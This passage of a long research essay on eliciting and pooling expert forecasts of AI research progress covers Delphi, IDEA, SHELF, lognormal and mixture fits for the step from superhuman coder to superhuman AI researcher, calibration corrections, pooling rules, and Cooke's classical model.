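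That reply shows that respondents who expect stagnation can choose an option that fits their view, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first figure or scenario they see. Only a second version of the question, with a slower bottom scenario, could show how large the effect is. The author said that FRI was running framing tests within LEAP.

The second objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even though that expert is also certain that "rapid" won't win, because one of the other two scenarios must get at least 38.5%. The report's author at first defended calling the figures probabilities, arguing that the panel's later verdict stands in for the truth and lets FRI reward accurate answers. In December 2025, after further criticism from the blogger titotal,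 FRI rewrote the result as a forecast of how the panel would vote.

The critics were right about this. The 2026 AGI question also relies on the panel's later verdict, but it avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, so the answer is an actual probability.

### Procedures for groups

Surveys record what people think before they have heard anyone else's reasons. Discussion among the experts can correct misunderstandings and bring out evidence that only one of them knows, but it also lets senior or confident people sway the others. Three well-known procedures are designed to keep the benefits of discussion without giving those people undue influence.

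In the **Delphi** method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, the experts don't meet. Each expert sends the organiser an estimate, usually with reasons. The organiser returns an anonymous summary, such as the median, the middle half of the answers and the arguments for unusually high or low ones. The experts then revise their estimates, and the organiser repeats the process until the answers stop changing much. Since the experts don't know who gave which answer, status and the fear of losing face should matter less.

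Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate individuals in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, worse in one and tied in two. However, many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions rather than specialists and unsolved problems. Delphi answers also tend to converge, but this can happen simply because people move towards the median, so a narrower final range may reflect conformity rather than greater certainty.

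**The IDEA protocol** (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) allows real discussion but doesn't ask for agreement. It has four steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a percentage for how likely the range is to contain the truth. The extremes come first so that the expert doesn't anchor on the best guess and make the range too narrow.
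2. *Discuss.* A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts compare evidence and check that they have understood the question in the same way.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. *Aggregate.* The organiser converts the ranges to the same level of confidence and averages them.

Suppose an expert's best guess for a research step is four years, and they are 60% confident that it will take between two and eight. To get an 80% interval, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, or 4/3. The lower end becomes 4 − 2 × 4/3, or about 1.3 years, and the upper end becomes 4 + 4 × 4/3, or about 9.3 years.

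Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' average forecasts were almost always more accurate than those of individual members, and discussion improved them further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. Discussion would also help with takeoff questions. Filan's misreading of the SC definition was noticed only because he was talking to one of its authors, and an expert filling in an online form could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing.

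**The Sheffield framework**, usually known as SHELF, is a workshop that produces a single distribution for the whole group. The experts first review a file of the relevant evidence. Each then privately writes down the plausible limits, the median and usually the quartiles, which split the probability into four equal parts. The facilitator displays the curves, and the experts explain why theirs differ. They then try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Experts can keep their own opinions, but they have to judge how much weight each argument deserves. Finally, the facilitator tells the group what its curve implies, such as a one-in-ten chance that the breakthrough will take more than 12 years, and the group adjusts the curve if that seems wrong.

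SHELF asks for the limits first to reduce anchoring and overconfidence, as IDEA does, and has experts write down their answers before the discussion to protect quieter experts. Dominant personalities can influence the agreed curve more than they could a private second estimate, so a lot depends on the facilitator. There are few direct tests of SHELF's accuracy. *A comparison of prior elicitation aggregation using the classical method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2021) used judgements that experts had made for a clinical trial. SHELF did better than the individual experts and two mathematical ways of combining their judgements, but this was a single case in medicine, where the experts had earlier trials to reason from.

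## Turning one expert's answers into a probability distribution

The organiser usually gets only a few numbers from each expert interview, such as a median and an 80% interval. A forecast also needs probabilities for durations the expert wasn't asked about, such as 20 years, and the organiser supplies these by choosing a probability curve. The choice of curve matters most for very short and very long durations, where the expert has given the least information.

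### Fitting a lognormal curve

In the step from SC to SAR in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside a 15% chance that no time is needed. Otherwise they estimated a median human-only time of 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10, and chose a lognormal distribution. The middle 80% of a bell curve is about 2.563 standard deviations wide, so the spread of the logarithm is:

σ = (ln 10 − ln 1.5) / 2.563 = ln(10/1.5) / 2.563 ≈ 0.74

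The median and σ completely determine a lognormal curve, so three numbers won't always fit one. The three that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave nearly do, because a lognormal with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years has a median of √(1.5 × 10), or about 3.9 years, which is close to their stated median.

The curve implies an average of 5.3 years, a 3% chance of finishing within one year and a 1.5% chance of needing more than 20. The last figure is sensitive to the 90th percentile, which Kokotajlo and Lifland give as 20 years, not 10, elsewhere in the same forecast. With a median of 4 years, that would make σ equal to ln(20/4) / 1.28, or about 1.26, and the chance of needing more than 20 years would be 10%. Both versions have the same median, so comparing medians would not reveal the difference.

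### The four cases behind the curve

Kokotajlo and Lifland got their overall answer by combining four possibilities:

| What the step from SC to SAR requires | Chance | Human-only time (median and 80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the first SC is already an SAR or very close | 15% | 0 years |
| New training tasks, but no more computing power than the SC needed | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
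| Training that would take much more computing power | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
| The solution to an open scientific problem | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

The new training tasks might include replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. If the tasks were much bigger, such as managing a team of AI agents through years of simulated research, training could need more computing power than the company has, and people would first have to find more efficient algorithms. The scientific problem might be how to grade research. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but judging whether a paper has advanced its field is much harder, and training on such judgements may need a new method.

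The percentages are rough, and Lunt objected that they are guesses. The last two rows have identical times, although they describe quite different obstacles. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't expect worse because their forecast assumes that an SC exists by March 2027, and they think most barriers that would block an SAR at that point would have blocked the SC too. This argument is persuasive for general weaknesses, such as an inability to carry out long plans, but less so for the skills that matter in this step, which researchers need and programmers don't.

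A distribution that combines several cases like this is called a mixture. To find the chance that the step is finished within a given time, the forecaster calculates that chance for each case, multiplies it by the case's probability and adds the results. Without the 15% chance of zero years, the mixture has a median of about 3.7 years and an 80% interval of about 1.3 to 12 years. The single lognormal that Kokotajlo and Lifland used to approximate it is somewhat narrower, with a 1.5% chance of needing more than 20 years, compared with just under 3% for the mixture.

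That error is small compared with the uncertainty about the percentages. A more serious problem is that the single curve is harder to update, because it no longer shows why the step might take a long time. Suppose people worked on the step for four years without success. The case that needs only new training tasks would then fall from 29% of the remaining probability to about 6%, and a forecaster with the mixture could see that the obstacle was probably computing power or science. Similarly, a large new supply of chips should shorten the computing case but might do little for the scientific one. A forecaster with only the single curve would have to guess how far to move the whole curve.

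### Other curves, and room for "zero" and "never"

The lognormal is a convention, and other curves can fit the same answers. The gamma distribution, for example, is also skewed and has two parameters. A gamma curve with the same 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years has a median of about 4.4 years and a 0.3% chance of exceeding 20 years, a fifth of the chance under the lognormal.

Earlier analyses of the AI Impacts surveys fitted gamma curves to each respondent's three answers. Adamczewski found that when a curve couldn't match all three, it often matched only two, and the one it missed was always the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%.

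The method of fitting was partly to blame. It minimised the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's, so an error of five percentage points counted the same at 50% as at 99%. But moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of a longer wait by a factor of six. Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss instead, which is

−Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

where p is the respondent's probability at each point and q is the curve's. This penalises a curve heavily for being almost certain when the respondent was not. He also used free-form curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change made much difference to the combined result of the survey, because most of the original fits were acceptable. With only one expert, or four, there may be too few good fits to hide a bad one.

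Lognormal and gamma curves leave no room for zero years or for "never", so a forecaster has to add both separately:

chance of success within t years = p₀ + (1 − p₀ − p∞) × F(t)

Here p₀ is the chance that no time is needed, p∞ is the chance that success never comes, and F is the curve for the times in between. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 15% chance of zero time lowers the overall median for the step from 4 years to 3.4. If a forecaster also gave a 5% chance to "never", the median would rise only to 3.6 years, but the time by which success is 90% likely would rise from 9.6 years to about 12.4. The average would become infinite, which is a good reason not to report averages for breakthroughs.

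Asking experts directly about "never" is better than inferring it from their other answers. In the AI Impacts survey, at least 15% of respondents who estimated the chance of machines taking over every occupation within 50 years answered 0%. A 0% answer could mean never or in 60 years.

### How often the truth falls inside the interval

A curve that fits an expert's answers perfectly is only as accurate as those answers. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and researchers can measure how much too narrow when the true values become known.

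Software development is a useful comparison because developers estimate the time for technical work they understand. *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* reports that intervals meant to be 90% certain typically contain the actual effort only 60–70% of the time. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken cite an experiment in which student programmers gave intervals they were 98% sure of. Those intervals contained the true value 60% of the time, and training raised that to only about 70%.

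Professionals rarely find out how accurate their intervals are. Jørgensen and colleagues looked through more than 100 industrial projects and found that about 30% had used effort intervals for individual activities, but only three had recorded the actual effort in a way that allowed comparison with the intervals.

Experts are less overconfident than nonexperts, but their intervals are still too narrow. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts gave 75% intervals for four quantities. On average, these intervals contained the true value 46% of the time, compared with 12% for nonexperts. Overconfidence can be even greater in general estimation tasks. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants' 90% intervals contained the truth about a third of the time. Organisers often ask for 80% intervals because,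 as *Health Opportunity Costs* notes, these typically show less overconfidence than wider ones.

A forecaster can use these results to widen an expert's curve. If a 90% interval contains the truth only 65% of the time, its half-width is 0.935 true standard deviations instead of 1.645, so the true standard deviation is about 1.76 times the one the expert's interval implies. For the step from SC to SAR, this correction raises σ from 0.74 to 1.30 and widens the 80% interval from 1.5–10 years to roughly 0.75–21 years. It assumes that researchers forecasting a breakthrough are no more overconfident than developers planning ordinary work, but the researchers are probably more overconfident.

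Correcting each expert by their own record would be better, but it takes more test questions than most organisers can ask. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) examines the common practice of comparing the share of an expert's intervals that contain the truth with the share the expert said would. With ten questions, an expert whose 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time has only a 30% chance of getting exactly eight right. An expert whose 80% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of getting eight or more. With ten questions, organisers can spot a badly overconfident expert, but they can't reliably tell a good expert from a mediocre one.

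Widening the interval also doesn't correct a wrong median. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, which was still too short.

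Applying the same ratio to the step from SC to SAR would raise the median from 4 years to about 6.5, but there is no good reason to apply it automatically. The students were planning their own work, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland were estimating how long other people would take to do something new. Jørgensen and colleagues cite evidence that software developers tend to underestimate large tasks but overestimate small ones. Energy experts, who were also judging a whole field, were too pessimistic about the cost of solar power.

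### Does a long wait make success less likely?

Each curve also assumes something about how the chance of success changes as years pass without the breakthrough. The simplest assumption is that the chance stays the same each year, which produces an exponential distribution. With a median of 4 years, that chance would be about 16% a year. A team that had already failed for 20 years would still have a median of 4 years to go.

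There is good reason to expect the yearly chance of solving a problem to fall the longer it stays open. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a 30% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 3% chance. The average chance in the first year is 16.5%. After ten years, nearly all of the easy problems have been solved, and the average chance for those still open is about 4%. The average falls because a problem still open after ten years is probably a hard one, not because any problem has become harder. But the chance may rise if the field keeps gaining researchers or better tools.

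In Kokotajlo and Lifland's lognormal, the chance of finishing the step in a given year, if it hasn't been finished already, rises and then falls. It is 3% in the first year, 24% in the fifth, 20% in the eleventh and 15% in the twenty-first. They didn't argue for this pattern, which results from using a lognormal.

### A base rate from mathematical conjectures

Mathematics provides an outside check because many of its open problems have a known starting date and a clear end. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, took 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled. A constant chance of being settled of about 1% a year, or an average wait of about 100 years, fitted the data reasonably well. A lognormal and two other curves fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from these data whether the chance falls with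 time. The number of mathematicians had also been growing, which hides any pattern in how hard the problems were.

They used the 1% rate to estimate a 41% chance that somebody would solve the P versus NP problem by 2024. That figure counts from 1971, when the problem was posed. But by 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 years, and under a constant rate, those years don't make a later solution any more likely. The chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was about 11%. Nobody solved it by 2024. Forecasters can make the same mistake with AI breakthroughs if they count from the year the problem was first posed.

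Bergal fitted a similar list in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* and got a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures were still open after that long. She suggested that such figures could inform estimates for open theoretical problems in AI. At 1% a year, a problem has about a 10% chance of being solved within ten years, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's scientific case in *AI 2027* implies about 80%.

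Much of this gap comes from the choice of problems. Conjectures become famous partly by resisting proof, so Wikipedia's lists tend to leave out the ones that were settled quickly. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems is a fairer test because he wrote it before the problems were solved. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted 13 resolutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under 2% of the list a year, which would give a half-life of about 35 years. AI companies also have an easier target than mathematicians, since any method that produces an SAR will do, whereas a mathematician has to settle one exact statement. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that unaided people would almost certainly solve an open scientific problem within 15 years.

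In 2026, AI broke the historical pattern. In July it settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were fully solved, and that the papers covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If the 63% also holds for those 90, about 57 of them were fully solved. At a rate of 1% of the 500 a year, solving that many would have taken more than a decade. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*), which dated from 1859 (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*).

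A forecaster can no longer use the old rate to predict when a conjecture will be resolved. The rate may still be relevant to human-only time, which by definition excludes help from AI. But the 2026 results also weaken the idea that a problem open for a century must be extremely hard. OpenAI's model used about three hours of ordinary computing per result on average. Some of those problems may have stayed open mainly because nobody had tried the right combination of known methods, and the same could be true of problems in AI research.

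It's less clear that AI research will speed up as much as mathematics has. In August 2026, METR also examined seven records of improvement in algorithms, including the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. It found no clear acceleration in any of them, though it warned that AI companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. One of the seven, the best known bound on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices, had barely improved since 1990, but OpenAI settled the question of how fast this can be done three months after METR's study.

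## Combining several experts into one forecast

A takeoff model usually needs one probability curve, but a forecaster who has interviewed several experts has several. The forecaster can combine them using one of a handful of standard rules. The choice of rule hardly matters if the experts roughly agree, but experts on breakthroughs often don't. In the example below, the longest estimate is 25 times the shortest, and the combined chance of success within a year ranges from less than 1% to 18%, depending on the rule.

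### Three experts and six rules

Suppose three experts estimate how long the same research step will take. Expert A's median is 1 year, B's is 5 and C's is 25. Each forecast is a lognormal distribution whose 80% interval runs from a third of the median to three times it, so B's interval is 1.7 to 15 years.

Fᵢ(t) is the probability that expert i gives to finishing within t years. The quantile Qᵢ(p) is the number of years at which that probability reaches p, so Qᵢ(50%) is the expert's median. Oᵢ(t) is the odds of finishing within t years, Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)).

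| Rule | Formula for n experts | Pooled 80% interval (years) | Pooled median (years) | Chance within one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t) | 0.6 to 40 | 5 | 18% |
| Average the quantiles in years | Q(p) = (1/n) Σ Qᵢ(p) | 3.4 to 31 | 10 | 0.3% |
| Average the quantiles in log years | ln Q(p) = (1/n) Σ ln Qᵢ(p) | 1.7 to 15 | 5 | 3% |
| Take the median | F(t) = median of the Fᵢ(t) | 1.7 to 15 | 5 | 3% |
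| Geometric mean of odds | O(t) = (O₁(t) × … × Oₙ(t))^(1/n) | 2.1 to 12 | 5 | 1.4% |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | O(t)^a, here with a = 1.5 | 2.8 to 9 | 5 | 0.2% |

To average probabilities, the forecaster picks a duration, reads the probability for it from each expert's curve, and takes the mean. For one year, A's curve gives 50%, B's gives 3% and C's gives almost nothing, so the average is 18%. Repeating this for every duration produces the pooled curve.

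To average quantiles in years, the forecaster picks a probability and averages the times the experts give for it. The pooled median is (1 + 5 + 25)/3, or about 10 years, and 25 of those 31 years come from C. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that this rule always gives the same mean as averaging probabilities (about 15 years here) but a lower variance. It shortens the long tail without lowering the mean, so the middle of the curve moves later.

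Averaging in log years treats A and C as equally far from B, since each differs from B by a factor of five. The pooled median is the cube root of 1 × 5 × 25, which is 5. Taking the median of the experts' probabilities at each duration gives the same curve here, but only because the example is symmetrical. B's probability is always the middle one, so the pooled curve is B's, and it would stay the same if C said 250 years instead of 25.

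Very long answers distort averages of years. According to Adamczewski, among the AI Impacts respondents who gave a 50% date for every occupation in 2023, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Answers of "never" are a bigger problem, because if C saw a 15% chance that the step would never succeed, C would have no 90% point to average, in years or in log years. Averaging probabilities would still work, and would give a pooled 5% chance of "never".

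### Where the disagreement goes

Averaging probabilities is the same as picking one of the experts at random and using that expert's curve. Disagreement between the experts therefore adds to the variance of the pooled forecast, as it did for the LEAP panel. In the three-expert example, disagreement accounts for about 70% of the pooled variance, measured on a log scale.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that averaging quantiles produces a curve whose variance doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. For example, averaging quantiles in log years gives 1.7 to 15 years whether the three medians are 4, 5 and 6.25 years or 1, 5 and 25 years. Averaging probabilities gives 1.6 to 15 years for the first set and 0.6 to 40 years for the second.

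*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely.

Averaging quantiles makes sense if the experts are estimating the same thing with separate random errors, because the truth is then probably somewhere in the middle. It makes less sense if they have different theories. A may think the step needs only new training tasks, while C thinks it requires solving an open scientific problem. If one of them is right, the answer is probably near 1 year or near 25. Disagreements about breakthroughs often seem to be of this kind, which is a good reason to average probabilities by default.

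Quantile averaging is appropriate for what Cooke calls interpolation. Suppose one expert gives two curves for the same step, one with fixed computing power and one with computing power doubling every year. A forecaster who wants a curve for a growth rate in between should average the quantiles, because the two curves reflect different assumptions about computing power rather than a disagreement.

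#### Tests of the two averages

Cooke compared the rules on 49 expert panels that had also answered questions with known answers. A calibration test at the 5% level rejected 28 of the 49 forecasts made by averaging quantiles, mostly because their ranges were too narrow, and two of those made by averaging probabilities. The test would reject two or three of 49 perfectly calibrated forecasts by chance.

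Lichtendahl and his co-authors prefer averaging quantiles to averaging probabilities, and compared the two using forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Economists forecasting inflation work from the same official data and probably give ranges that overlap a lot, so averaging probabilities may make the pooled range wider than it needs to be. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* reports that one rule can be better in the tails of a curve and the other in the middle. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, found that most of the pooling methods they tried performed about equally well, and that most beat both the simple average and the median. So averaging probabilities isn't always the most accurate rule, but it is safer when experts' ranges barely overlap.

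Averaging experts' single best guesses (their medians) is less accurate than averaging their probability curves and taking the median of the result. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged curve was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the medians was typically about 1.5 times as far from the truth as the median of the averaged curve.

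Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, says that a few enormous errors dominate averages of point forecasts, so recruiting more experts makes these averages worse. More experts help when each gives a probability distribution. This is a problem for informal polls like Kokotajlo's question about neuralese, which produced no ranges.

A forecaster also can't judge which panels to trust by how much their experts agree. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels and found that agreement didn't predict how well a panel performed. Experts who agreed with their colleagues were better calibrated on panels that were well calibrated overall, and worse calibrated on the others.

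### Pooling odds

An average of probabilities barely changes when a very small probability gets even smaller. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the average is still about 5%. The geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity helps if the second expert has strong evidence, but hurts if that expert is merely overconfident.

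*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against combining forecasts with the geometric mean. If one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right, the reader's probability is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. Another problem with the geometric mean is that a single forecast of 0% makes the combined probability 0%, whatever the other experts say.

Extremising pushes the combined forecast further from 50%. Suppose three experts each start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and get (7/3)³, or about 93%. The geometric mean of the experts' odds still gives 70%, because it doesn't account for the evidence being separate. Extremising corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power, *a*. With *a* = 1.5 the result is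 78%, and with *a* = 3 it is 93%.

Extremising has improved accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, but there are several reasons not to use it for breakthroughs. AI researchers share much of their evidence, so the correction would count some of it more than once. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow already, and extremising would narrow them further. It also pushes probabilities away from 50%, which is the wrong starting point for many of the probabilities on a curve. Before seeing any evidence, an expert might give a hard research step a 5% chance of being finished within a year, and extremising would lower that figure as if it reflected evidence against finishing in that time. In the three-expert example, extremising produces an interval of 2.8 to 9 years, which excludes the medians of A and C.

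### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the AI Impacts survey

Adamczewski tried several of these rules on the answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The original analysis had averaged probabilities and treated the questions about tasks and occupations separately. He took the median instead and combined the answers to the two questions, giving each question equal weight.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
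|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, averaging probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, taking the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.)

Switching from the average to the median changed the result a lot. For 2040, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities that machines would be able to do every occupation, but a minority gave high ones. The minority raises the average and barely affects the median, so the median probability is lower. For 2500, most respondents gave probabilities close to 100%, but a minority who expect a very long wait lower the average, so the median is higher. The median forecast is therefore narrower at both ends, much as it was when A and C did not affect it.

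For 2080 and 2100, the answers about occupations form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Any pooled figure for those years describes an opinion few respondents hold.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether he takes medians of probabilities or of years, though he hadn't proved this. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) had shown that the two agree under certain conditions. It also showed that the median is better calibrated than the average if the experts are independent and well calibrated, but AI researchers are unlikely to be either.

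Merging the questions also had a large effect. Adamczewski merged them because he thought readers given both dates would pick one, usually the earlier. Of seven articles he found that cited either date, six gave only the date for tasks. But the two dates differ because the questions were worded differently, so the merged date of 2073 is partly a compromise between wordings.

The way Adamczewski fitted each respondent's curve barely mattered. He could use the geometric mean of odds only by capping extreme probabilities, because so many curves reached 0% or 100%, and the result then depended on the cap. With a cap at roughly 10% and 90%, the result was close to the ordinary average, but he considered that cap too severe because the survey questions already used 10% and 90% points.

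He is most confident about showing how much the respondents differ, a change that doesn't affect the pooled curve. For 2048, the middle half of their probabilities ran from 1% to 60%. For 2103 it ran from 25% to 100%, so at least a quarter of respondents appeared certain. Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, took this as a sign of overconfidence. That may be right, but respondents were never asked about 2103. The survey's fixed-years questions stopped at 40 or 50 years, so the 2103 figures come from curves fitted to their answers.

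### Cooke's classical model

All of these rules treat the experts equally. The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the procedure:

1. **Seed questions.** The organiser writes questions from the experts' own field, usually about ten. The organiser knows the answers or will learn them soon, and the experts don't know them.
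2. **Ranges.** For each seed question and each question of real interest, every expert gives a 5% point, a median and a 95% point. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
3. **Calibration score.** The organiser counts how often the true answers fell in each interval. The score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were right would do at least this badly by chance. For example, suppose three of ten answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. A perfectly calibrated expert would have that many misses or more about 7% of the time. With five misses the figure is 0.2%.
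4. **Information score.** Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones. The organiser compares each expert's curve with a flat one that covers all the experts' answers.
5. **Weights.** Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the organiser chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the best score.
6. **Pooling.** The organiser averages the experts' probabilities using these weights, so F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t).

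The calibration score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ), where N is the number of seed questions, sⱼ is the share of true answers that fell in interval j, and pⱼ is the probability the expert gave that interval. The information score is the average of Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/rⱼ) over the questions, where rⱼ is the flat curve's probability for interval j.

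Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands or more. An expert therefore can't get much weight just by giving narrow ranges. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 seed questions on topics like fish catches. The expert with the narrowest ranges had the worst calibration score, about two in a billion. Only two experts received any weight, one 65% and the other 35%.

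Giving B and C those weights and A none would change the pooled interval in the three-expert example from 0.6–40 years to 2.1–42 years. The median would rise from 5 years to about 8, and the chance of success within a year would fall from 18% to 2%. Weighting can matter as much as the choice of pooling rule, so the seed questions have to be good.

#### Tests against equal weights

Testing the weights on the same seed questions that produced them would favor them, so Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from about 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted forecast had a better combined score than the equally weighted one in 42 of 49 panels. Nearly all of the gain came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster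 would average 0.5.

They also checked whether the differences between experts were luck by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration would beat 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts are better calibrated than others.

There are still reasons for caution. Cooke helped to develop the method and took part in all of these tests. The weights were also unstable in some panels. In a study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received weight on at least one set of 13 seed questions, but seven of those eight went from no weight to all of it depending on the set. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, found that weights from a different scoring rule were competitive with the classical model's. The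 tests also cover only seed questions. None of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed had later data on the questions the organisers wanted answered.

### Seed questions for AI breakthroughs

Good seed questions closely resemble the questions being forecast. According to Colson and Cooke, general-knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people, and experts' scores on them don't predict how well they will judge questions in their own field. Asking for the dates of famous AI advances wouldn't work either, because AI researchers remember them.

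The easiest way to test experts is to ask them to forecast measurements due within a few months, such as the length of software tasks that METR finds the next models can complete. But these forecasts mostly test whether an expert can extend a trend. An expert who does that well may have no special insight into how long it will take to discover a new method.

Questions based on AI companies' project records would be closer to what the experts are forecasting. An organiser could ask researchers at one company how long a team at another took to get from its first experiment to a method that worked in a flagship model. For projects from before AI gave much help, the answer would even approximate how long the work takes humans alone. The organiser would have to include abandoned projects, since optimists would score too well on successes alone. The companies would also have to release the records,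 which they have little reason to do.

Even these projects lasted only months or a few years, and somebody thought them feasible enough to start. No seed question can test whether an expert is right about a step that might take unaided people 25 years. Small panels add another problem because the method can give all the weight to one expert, as its usual version did in 13 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. If that happened on a panel of four AI researchers, the takeoff forecast would rest on the opinion of one person, chosen using questions that can't test forecasts about such long steps.

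For now, it seems better to use seed questions only to widen experts' ranges, since about three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' data failed the calibration test at the 5% level. An organiser could then average the experts' probabilities with equal weights and publish each expert's curve beside the pooled one.

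## What small panels of researchers and forecasters have said

Several small panels have considered how AI could change the pace of AI research. Most estimated how much AI would speed up the work rather than how long a missing breakthrough would take, so their answers are more useful for estimating the progress multiplier than for estimating human-only time. Organisers often recruited members through friends and professional contacts, and few panels gave full probability distributions that a forecaster could pool.

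### Five researchers and a company of copies

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that AI had taken over all the work at their company. In this scenario, 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy had that employee's abilities but worked 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much mental labour. The computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on extra chips.

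Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) lists each person's answers. The researchers first estimated how quickly the imagined company would have finished a major project they had worked on. They then took the progress that AI companies would normally make in 3, 10 or 30 years, and estimated how long the imagined company would need for it. Dividing the normal time by the new one gives these speed-ups:

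| Researcher | One past project | About 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | 30 years or more | Four separate gains, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 (for 5 years) | – | – | – |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | – | – | 20 (for 60 years) | 400 to 20,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – | – |
| 5 | – | 3 | 5 to 10 | – | about 1.5 |

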